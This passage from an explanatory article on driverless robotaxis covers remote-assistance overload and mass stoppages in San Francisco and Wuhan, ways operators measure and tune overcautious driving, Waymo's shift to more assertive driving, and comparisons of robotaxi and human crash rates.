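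Senator Edward J. Markey's office has promised a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how much signal delay is acceptable. It would also require companies to report on the staff's work. Zoox already tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when they can't keep up.

### Why stops come in clusters

An invented example shows how quickly a remote assistance centre can run out of people. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once in ten minutes, and an answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time:

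people busy = requests per minute × minutes per answer = 100 × 0.5 = 50

An operator would want about 60 people on shift, because requests arrive unevenly. If a city-wide event made every car request help ten times as often, there would be 1,000 requests a minute, and answering them all promptly would take 500 people. With only 70 on shift, the operator could answer 140 a minute. Each car would then get an answer about once every seven minutes instead of every minute, and would spend most of that time standing still.

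An operator has a strong reason not to staff for the worst day, since more than 400 people would be idle on every other day. Driverless cars running the same software tend to need help with the same thing at the same time, such as a traffic light that has lost power. Human drivers don't have this problem because each of them can decide what to do.

Stopped cars also block one another. After the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some driverless taxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

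A shared network or server can also fail, and then even a fully staffed centre can do little, because the cars' requests don't reach it.

### San Francisco in 2023

San Francisco's emergency services complained about stopped driverless cars well before any of the large stoppages. By August 2023 the fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year in which the cars got in its way. That month about ten Cruise cars stalled together in the North Beach district, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival several miles away.

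City and County of San Francisco officials reported in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides for state regulators, that unexpected stops had lasted from minutes to hours. They had to rely on city records because Cruise did not disclose how long the stops lasted. They also argued that eye contact, a gesture or a few words with a driver resolve a problem much faster than a call to a company's support line. Their complaints led to no lasting technical fix at Cruise. The company lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and it later closed.

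### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in streets already jammed.

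ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 long stops that day. Other accounts, including that of the county transport authority, SFCTA, described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars. That can't be right, because Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The fleet averaged about two long stops per car. Its cars successfully crossed the 7,000 dark signals about four or five times for every long stop, though some of the stops may have happened elsewhere.

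The blocked streets held up emergency crews. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, SFCTA reports, and Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two more.

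The company was slow to take its cars off the road. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives a timeline based on text messages from Lurie, the city's mayor. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie texted its chief executive that one of her cars was keeping a fire engine from a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. Every trip that began in the two hours before the pause could add to the queue of questions that staff were already failing to clear. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told Lurie that all the reported locations were clear, and the service resumed the next day.

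Overload was probably the main cause, though CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports instead that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account is more specific, and a backlog of requests can form only if the requests arrive. Patchy coverage may well have made things worse.

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation check during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". With a few dozen cars and somebody always free to answer, the check caused almost no delay. The company kept it as the fleet grew, and it had worked during smaller power cuts. The delay depended on how many cars requested confirmation at once, so a simulation of one car at a junction with its traffic lights out would not have revealed the problem.

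Afterwards Waymo sent the whole fleet an update that tells cars when the power is out in their area, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also changed its emergency procedures, gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. Reducing the number of questions is probably a better remedy than hiring people to answer them, because it works however large the fleet becomes. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it could now handle surges better, but it would not say how many staff it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

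Two outside experts wanted regulators to go further, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University thought regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which would also damage roads and phone masts. A single badly placed car can matter even without a disaster. On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

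### The Fourth of July fireworks

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. When they left, Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic around the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some stood so long that their batteries ran flat. Sources differ on how many cars were stranded: ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports about a dozen. No official duration has been published, but one driver was stuck in the jam for two hours, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*.

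Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures, which is partly fair, since the crowds also overwhelmed the city's buses. But on the edge of the Presidio, other Waymo cars lined up behind a disabled one instead of driving round it, and the queue behind them stretched far into the park. In SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a resident describes drivers slowly realising that these cars were not going to move, then overtaking them one by one. The software had presumably mistaken a broken-down car for the end of a traffic queue, much as it might mistake a parked delivery van for one waiting at a red light. The update for power cuts could not help because the traffic signals were not the problem.

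Roadside crews and tow trucks cleared the cars that night. Two weeks later Lurie asked the state for tougher rules in a letter described in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He cited reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency services had not worked as designed. He asked for working overrides, more openness from operators about major events, and proof that their systems can handle large incidents. The claim about the overrides is second-hand but deserves checking, because an override is the quickest way for a firefighter to clear the road when nobody answers the phone.

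A simpler remedy is to keep the cars off the road, as Waymo did on 18 November 2026 when it suspended service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay during a storm, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Several of its cars still stalled in traffic on flooded streets that week, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, accepts such bans only as a short-term measure. He told ABC7 that a janitor going home at night and a technician on the way to an emergency room still need a ride when conditions are difficult.

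### Wuhan, March 2026

The largest known stoppage in China began on the evening of 31 March 2026, when Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, in a video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A hundred cars would be up to a tenth of the local fleet if it had more than 1,000 cars, as Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports.

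These cars stopped in more dangerous places than Waymo's had. Some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, and other vehicles ran into the back of several of them, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into moving traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The longest wait was nearly two hours. TechNode found that emergency buttons in the cars failed and that the customer hotlines were busy. At least one passenger did get through, after waiting ten minutes for staff who were due in five, according to the screen.

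The police said only that the cause was a system failure. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a commentary on a Chinese news portal, the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, so their software stopped them where they were. Customer service also told the passenger who got through that it was a network fault. This explanation is plausible, but Baidu had not published a cause or described its repairs by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

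Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day. Service resumed in August in outlying districts with simpler roads and less traffic. The final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require the software itself to handle a weak connection or a failure of remote assistance. If the commentary is correct, this requirement is right, because a car whose sensors and steering still work can usually leave a fast lane without help.

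### When stopping moves the risk

Stopping lowers the total risk when the car can't drive safely and stops out of other people's way. A car with a failed sensor endangers almost nobody while it sits in a parking bay. Stopping in a quiet residential street for ten seconds while an agent looks at a fallen branch is also worthwhile.

Stopping in the road is more dangerous when the surrounding traffic is faster. A driver doing 40 km/h needs roughly 25 metres to react and stop, and one doing 80 km/h needs nearly 70. On an elevated road at night, the stationary car's passengers are in danger too, because they have to either stay in the car or walk through traffic.

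How long the car waits matters as much as where it waits. Crossing a dark junction exposes the car to a small risk once, but the risk of standing in the junction grows with every minute. A confirmation check can therefore be sensible when the answer takes five seconds and harmful when it takes ten minutes. Software that measures only its own car's chance of a collision doesn't distinguish between the two waits, because the car is equally unlikely to hit anything during either. Operators could limit the wait, after which the car would cross carefully or clear the junction. They could also stop sending out new trips once the queue for remote staff passes a certain length, which is similar to the precaution Zoox already takes.

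Most of the people who bear this risk have no say in it. Waymo's target rates for stops and strandings do little to protect them, because a car stopped outside a fire station adds about as much to the rate as one outside a supermarket.

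## How operators measure caution and adjust it

Overcautious driving is harder to measure than crashes, which leave damage and a report. There is no record of a needless ten-second wait at a junction unless the operator's software logs it. To make its cars less cautious, an operator has to decide which waits were needless and how many it will accept.

### Impeded progress

Waymo addresses overcautious driving through its impeded progress criterion, one of the twelve it applies before each release. The criterion covers improper stops, slowings and strandings, but not waiting at a red light. In an improper stop, the car stands still when it should be moving but later recovers. In a slowing, the car moves too slowly. A stranding ends only when people retrieve the car.

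Reviewers compare the new release's predicted performance with target rates. Favarò and colleagues give "duration normalized by exposure" as one example, which could mean minutes of improper stopping per 1,000 miles. If reviewers measure minutes, a twenty-minute stop counts as much as forty thirty-second stops. Dividing by miles lets them compare a small fleet with a large one.

The targets address four concerns:

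- stops and slowings near fast roads, such as a car halted on a freeway slip road
- delay to other vehicles
- trips that the car cannot finish, and cars that cannot take another booking and have to be fetched from somewhere other than a depot
- the crashes that stops and slowings may add to the predicted total.

Waymo does not publish the target rates but says they depend partly on the size of the deployment. That makes sense, because the effect on a city depends on the total number of blockages, which grows with the fleet. Suppose each car drives 200 miles a day and blocks a lane for ten minutes once every 10,000 miles. A fleet of 100 cars would cause two blockages a day, and a fleet of 4,000 would cause 80.

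Waymo classes impeded progress as a matter of driving behaviour rather than service operations. That category fits slightly awkwardly, because the length of a stop often depends on how soon a remote agent answers, as it did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Waymo reviews staff readiness separately, so that review and the review of driving behaviour must both take into account a forecast of how many cars will need help at once.

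### Gaps, waits and hard braking

The most direct measure of timidity is the gap a car will accept. Engineers can log every gap in the oncoming traffic and whether the car took it. The average accepted gap is a misleading summary, though, because it depends on the traffic. If cars arrive at random, a driver who takes every gap longer than T seconds accepts gaps with this average length:

average accepted gap = T + 1/q

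A driver who takes any gap of at least six seconds will accept gaps averaging 11 seconds when 720 cars an hour are passing, and 26 seconds when only 180 are, despite being equally cautious in both cases. A better measure of caution than the average accepted gap is how often the car takes a gap of a given length, compared with human drivers at the same kind of junction.

That comparison needs good data on how people drive. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) proposed that automated cars should "merge into the local driving culture", and reported how people drive on an open road, follow other cars and change lanes. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025) draws on SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded people driving their own cars. Its online tools let engineers look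 up human norms by road type, traffic conditions, driver age and vehicle class, but engineers still have to choose which of those drivers the car should resemble.

Waiting time is closer to what people waiting behind the car care about. But an operator can shorten waits by letting its cars pull into dangerously small gaps in traffic, so the figure means little without a count of near misses.

Frequent hard braking can reveal a car that overreacts to harmless objects, such as a plastic bag it mistakes for a dog, but it may not reveal one that approaches every junction too slowly. The California DMV collects monthly reports of hard braking during testing. A count doesn't separate needless braking from braking that saved a cyclist, so someone has to review the individual events. Hard braking can also hurt people inside the car. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*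 (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres have injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, some of whom needed months off work.

### Requests, retrievals, ratings and complaints

The rate of requests to remote assistance shows how often the software has low confidence in a decision. Even if companies published this rate, outsiders would find it hard to interpret because many requests cause no delay. The operator can also lower the rate by setting the software to act on low-confidence decisions instead of requesting help. That change was probably right for traffic lights that had lost power, but it could be wrong for school buses.

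Retrievals are easy to count because somebody has to fetch the car, but counting them misses nearly all the shorter blockages. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that in over 96% of the 1,593 long stops during the power cut, the car eventually drove on by itself, so a count of retrievals would have included only about 60 of those stops.

Passenger ratings are a poor measure of overcaution because they leave out the other road users it delays. A passenger reading a phone may give five stars to a trip that held up a bus. Passengers are also unreliable at identifying what bothered them. Motional, an American robotaxi developer, found that a rider may blame high speed when the car was going an ordinary 35 mph on a road that had narrowed between parked cars.

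People outside the car do complain, but about very different things. Some of the angriest complaints in California are about noise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026). Residents of Santa Monica objected to cars beeping and humming around the clock at charging stations, and the dispute ended in lawsuits. Less cautious driving would not have solved their problem. Most drivers delayed by the cars probably never complain.

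### What regulators and cities record

Since 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission has had its own measure, the stoppage event. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts a stop as a stoppage event if the car cannot proceed without outside help and the stop lasts for a set minimum time. Outside help includes advice from a remote agent as well as a tow truck. The length of the stop is measured from when the car first stops, even if it stopped for an ordinary reason such as a red light.

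Operators report monthly fleet totals for stops of 30 seconds or more, along with the average and median time to resolve them. For each stop of two minutes or more in passenger service, they also report where and when it happened, whether a passenger was aboard and how it ended. They have to state whether the car blocked a travel lane, a bus stop, a crosswalk or the way out of a fire station, or stood within 7.5 feet of a railway line.

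Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had wanted to report only the stops that ended in retrieval. San Francisco's agencies thought even a record of every call for remote assistance could be helpful. The commission's compromise is sensible, because so few of the long stops in the power cut ended in retrieval.

Waymo reasonably objects that some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as waiting in a congested merge, and that only a review of each stop can show whether the car needed the agent's advice. The count is therefore probably higher than the number of software failures, and is a better measure of how often a car stood still for a long time.

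The public seldom sees these records. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Waymo would not tell the commission how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later Waymo released the figure voluntarily, but said it still considered its routine stoppage reports confidential. Waymo's public files on individual driverless stops for the first two quarters of 2025 contain only one row each, according to Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the commission's data. Waymo had presumably removed the rest.

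San Francisco's agencies said in a filing published by SFMTA, the city's transport agency, that their own records could not give a comprehensive view of how driverless cars had affected emergency crews during the power cut. They combined Waymo's data with dispatchers' waiting times, press and social media reports, and three events that directly affected firefighters.

### From counts to a rate

Zoox's filings contain enough to work out a rough rate. For April to June 2026, Platform Aeronaut lists 935 entries for long stops by Zoox's driverless cars in California, and about 197,000 miles in passenger service:

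935 stops ÷ 197,000 miles × 1,000 = 4.7 stops per 1,000 miles

That is one stop of at least two minutes every 211 miles, if each entry is a separate stop. The mileage may include miles with a safety driver aboard, in which case the driverless rate was higher.

The same calculation shows how a monthly average can hide a day with many stops. Waymo's cars drove 8.42 million miles in passenger service in California in December 2025, or about 272,000 miles on an average day. The 1,593 stops in the power cut come to 0.19 per 1,000 miles over the whole month, a twenty-fifth of Zoox's rate, but 5.9 per 1,000 miles over one average day's driving. Neither figure includes Waymo's other long stops.

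Averages can hide long blockages too. Imagine two fleets that each stop 1,000 times in a million miles. In the first, every stop lasts 76 seconds. In the second, 990 stops last 40 seconds and ten last an hour. Both fleets average about 76 seconds per stop, and the second looks better by the median, which is 40 seconds compared with 76 for the first.

The people behind the cars would disagree. If a stopped car blocks the only lane, each new arrival joins the queue, and the total delay grows with the square of the time:

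total delay = ½ × arrivals per minute × (minutes blocked)²

With five cars arriving each minute, the first fleet delays other drivers by about 4,000 minutes in total. The second delays them by about 91,000 minutes, nearly all of it from the ten long stops. Real drivers would turn round or squeeze past, so the true difference is smaller, but an operator should still track its longest stops separately. Outsiders could do the same if they had access to the commission's records of individual stops.

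### "Confidently assertive"

Waymo told the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025 that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that cars which are too passive become disruptive, and that the change was necessary for the service to grow in a city as busy as San Francisco. He also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so when a delivery truck blocks the lane, a person goes round it, as Waymo's cars now do.

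People had already noticed Waymo's cars driving more assertively. One driver saw two of them change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. At a multi-lane four-way stop, a car set off alongside the vehicle next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A man on a crosswalk was startled when a car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them.

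Some passengers liked the result. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in the cars, used to avoid taking them downtown because one had got stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes. She now thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars more closely than a person would.

A car that goes round a delivery truck is driving less rigidly, and one that sets off promptly at a junction is driving less conservatively. Making an illegal U-turn and failing to signal are not examples of either. Ludwick would not discuss particular violations, so it isn't clear whether the new driving style caused them or they were ordinary errors.

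Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, expressed the public's ambivalence. She doesn't want to sit behind a car that comes to a complete stop in an empty street, and she rolls through stop signs herself when she thinks it's safe. But she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when that is safe. A friend had told her of a Waymo car rolling through a stop sign, although the company says its cars are designed to stop fully.

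In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. The car was passing a stopped vehicle at 17 mph, braked hard and struck the child at 6 mph, causing no serious injury. Waymo argued that a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph. In the letter *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, Debes (2026), a retired accident reconstructionist, replied that the car should have been going slower before it braked. He calculated that it could have stopped just in time from 16 mph.

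His arithmetic is nearly right. With the same braking over the same distance, the speed at impact would have been:

√(16² − (17² − 6²)) = √3 ≈ 1.7 mph

Slightly earlier braking would have removed even that. Debes wants the cars to pass stopped vehicles at no more than 10 mph, which would add over a minute to half a mile of street lined with them. That delay seems minor outside a school at drop-off time but substantial across a whole city. Nobody has shown that earlier software would have driven more slowly there, so the crash isn't evidence about the change in driving style.

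### What happened to crashes, violations and delay

Waymo has not published a comparison of its cars before and after the change. The company told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but this figure was cumulative, so it would change slowly even if the cars began driving differently. If the crash rate doubled over the latest tenth of the miles, the overall rate would rise by only 10%.

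The state's quarterly data are more recent. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, another unofficial compilation, shows 7.1 collisions per 100,000 Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025, up 0.9 from the quarter before. Complaints fell by 2, to 13.0. This is weak evidence of the expected trade of less annoyance for more crashes. There were 266 collisions in the later quarter and roughly 166 in the earlier one, and with counts that small, chance would produce a difference in rates this large about one time in six. The counts also include minor collisions and those caused by other drivers. People were already noticing the new driving style by September, so the earlier quarter is not a clean baseline.

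When an operator makes its cars more assertive, it can measure the benefits long before it can measure any rise in collisions. Waymo's reviewers receive what the company calls a hillclimbing report, which supplements the twelve criteria with measures that change often enough to compare one release with the next. If an update shortens the wait at left turns, a few thousand turns are enough to detect it. But to have a good chance of detecting a 10% rise in collisions on the road, Waymo would need about 1,600 collisions before the change and 1,600 after, which would take a year and a half each at 266 collisions a quarter. The company therefore has to rely on simulation to estimate the effect on collisions.

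In simulation, faster driving does not always lead to more failures. *Drive My Way* (2026) includes a test of SimLingo, an existing driving model, with instructions to drive aggressively or conservatively. The aggressive style cut travel time by 23% and lowered the comfort score from 27.0 to 18.6, but the car succeeded on about 66% of its routes in either style. This is limited evidence about commercial taxis, because the software failed on about a third of its routes and simulated road users don't get annoyed or frightened.

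The effect of the new driving style on traffic violations is also unclear. Police in California could not ticket a driverless car in 2025, so there was no count of tickets to compare. Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses that autumn, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the new style contributed. Close calls usually leave no official record. A CNN investigation summarised by Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, found some involving pedestrians and cyclists, but its list of incidents does not show how often they happen.

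For delay, the quantity that the change was meant to improve, Waymo has published no figures.

### How other companies describe their style

Motional focuses on passenger comfort. Trained staff log uncomfortable moments on a tablet during test rides, and the company also uses biometric measurements to pinpoint when a rider became nervous. Engineers compare these moments with the car's acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). They say they could train one model for Boston and another for Los Angeles. Motional also says that its cars won't speed, run red lights or tailgate. Its method should make the ride smoother, but the company learns little from it about the drivers behind the car.

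Tesla lets owners of its ordinary cars choose a driving style. The boldest, called Mad Max, drives faster and changes lanes more often. Owners have to supervise the car, so these settings are a poor guide to how Tesla's driverless taxis drive. Regulators can also treat a driving style as a defect. In 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

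Zoox has publicly taken a stricter position than Waymo. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions. The company said that human drivers often do this but that it did not meet Zoox's own standards. Waymo cites human habit as a reason for crossing the line to pass a parked truck. The two positions are compatible, since Waymo's case involves a blocked lane and Zoox's mostly careless positioning, but neither company has published a rule for distinguishing such cases.

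### Drivership

Waymo's attempt at such a rule is a concept it calls drivership. In Waymo's *Introducing Drivership*, good driving means behaviour that matches what society expects, within what is physically and technically possible. It includes courtesy and local custom as well as crash risk. The company separates three kinds of expectation:

- Normative expectations are about how people ought to drive.
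- Empirical expectations are about how they are likely to drive, judging by past behaviour.
- Furtherance expectations are about what drivers could do to make the roads work better for everyone.

Waymo gives the example of drunk driving. People expect some drivers to be drunk, but they also think drivers ought to be sober, and sober driving would save lives. Good driving follows the normative expectation, which is what people think drivers ought to do.

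The scheme helps assess the behaviours that people noticed in San Francisco. A car that copied the average local driver would roll through stop signs and cross the line to go round parked delivery trucks. Rolling through a stop sign is common there, so it meets an empirical expectation, but that alone doesn't make it good driving. Crossing the line can be good driving, even though the traffic code generally forbids it, because most people probably think a driver ought to go round a parked truck when the way is clear.

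Drivership is weakest where people disagree about what drivers ought to do. Drossler holds one standard for herself and another for the car. A cyclist and a delivery driver will have different views on how closely a car may pass. Waymo doesn't say whose view should prevail or how to measure it. Its collision tests use NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, as a numerical benchmark for emergency responses, but it describes no equivalent for courtesy. Drivership is still useful, because under it a company can't defend a manoeuvre merely by saying that people do it.

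### Is assertive driving more predictable?

Supporters of assertive driving often argue that it is also safer, because people can more easily predict a car that drives like the cars around it and so are less likely to hit it. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports that experts' expectations for automated cars included behaving like a predictable "good driver" and avoiding overcaution that disrupts traffic.

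The simulator experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that timid cars can be hard to read, but assertive cars can also confuse other drivers. In the driving experiment reported in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants thought the automated cars were trying to get ahead of them, and one called them "aggressive, reckless". Others complained that they couldn't tell what the cars intended. Some responded by speeding up to merge in front. An assertive car could therefore provoke the conflict it was meant to avoid, although this evidence comes from participants' comments, not crash counts.

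How well people can predict a car's behaviour also depends on what they are used to. San Franciscans had learned over years that a Waymo car would wait for them. The man on the crosswalk was startled because the car no longer did, even though a human driver might have pulled away just as promptly. Many residents learned of the change from the way the cars drove. A change of driving style can therefore make cars less predictable for a while, even if the new style is closer to normal driving. Operators could reduce this risk by introducing such changes gradually and announcing them.

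The argument that assertive driving prevents crashes by making a car more predictable is strongest when the car takes its turn promptly, signals early and makes its next move clear. It doesn't cover a sudden lane change or a U-turn where a sign forbids it, which are assertive but harder to foresee. The link between predictable driving and fewer crashes is plausible but untested. Waymo is best placed to test it, because it could run its old and new driving styles on the same streets in the same weeks and publish the rates of collisions, hard braking and delay for both.

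## What the crash record shows

So far, Waymo has published crash rates only for its driverless fleet as a whole, alongside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. Rates matter because raw counts rise with the size of the fleet. The Los Angeles Times reported that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while the rate per million miles fell.

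### Building a fair comparison

The human benchmark comes from police records, while Waymo's crash data come from the reports that operators must send to NHTSA, which include very minor contacts. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and few people would call the police about such a minor collision.

Ignoring this difference in reporting can exaggerate the risk of automated cars. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers test cars up to March 2017, reports one accident per 42,017 miles for automated cars and about one per 500,000 for conventional cars. But California required the test companies to report crashes with any amount of damage, which probably explains much of the gap. Waymo's main comparisons therefore use only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, because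 both sources record these more reliably.

The comparison also has to use crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet that drove exactly like the public would look over 70% worse if its rate were compared with 1.9.

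People also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its benchmark for these:

corrected benchmark = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

This adds 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because it has no estimate of how many go unreported.

The last adjustment is for location. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average across the city is three. A taxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five. Waymo weights its benchmark this way, using small map cells. It can't do the same for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. If its cars drive late at night more than most people do, the benchmark is too low, because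 human crash rates are higher then.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77:

1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77) = 82% fewer

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, a difference of 841. In September Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. It cautiously assumes at least one injured person per crash, but the difference of 841 crashes is an estimate, not a minimum. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human benchmark would be 2.56 crashes per million miles and the difference would be about 514 crashes, still a 74% reduction.

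Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, from a benchmark of 0.21 per million miles to 0.01 (both rounded). Its percentages imply only 3 such crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, where the benchmark predicts 58. A count of 3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, and even 85% would be a large effect.

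The interval accounts only for random variation. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police classify it that way in their report. It marks the severity as unknown until it gets the report, so the number of serious crashes could rise.

Airbag crashes are more numerous, with about 80 against an expected 437, also 82% fewer. They also give a rough idea of the trend. An older calculation on the same website uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. In the roughly 200 million miles since then, there were about 46, or 0.23 per million. About half of those miles were driven in 2026, after people had noticed the more assertive driving. New cities and changes in Waymo's counting rules may explain part of the fall, and the software may have improved in other ways. But these numbers make it unlikely that assertive driving caused a large rise in severe crashes.

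The injury rates vary by city:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86, while the benchmark for human drivers varies more than threefold. The size of the reduction in a given city therefore depends mostly on the benchmark, which is a less certain estimate than Waymo's rate.

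### The insurers' institute runs its own comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It starts with 1,692 reports made to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. The researchers excluded about a quarter of these incidents because the event wasn't a crash, a person was driving, or the car wasn't on a public road.

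The researchers read the operator's description of each of the remaining 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. This method addresses both minor contacts and unreported crashes, but it relies on their judgement. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver.

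Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Its rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The researchers probably erred against Waymo, since only 68% of the files mentioned police involvement even among the crashes they were sure people would report.

In San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes, whereas Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap arises because Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes, for which the IIHS study found a 76% reduction. Most of the rest comes from the different benchmarks for human drivers in the city, which are 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's.

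Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and geography presumably accounts for most of the remaining factor of 3.6. The IIHS figure covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, while Waymo's covers San Francisco and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, since dense streets are more dangerous, but the IIHS benchmark is still useful as a harsh test. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, is still about 55% lower than the IIHS's overall human rate of 1.49.

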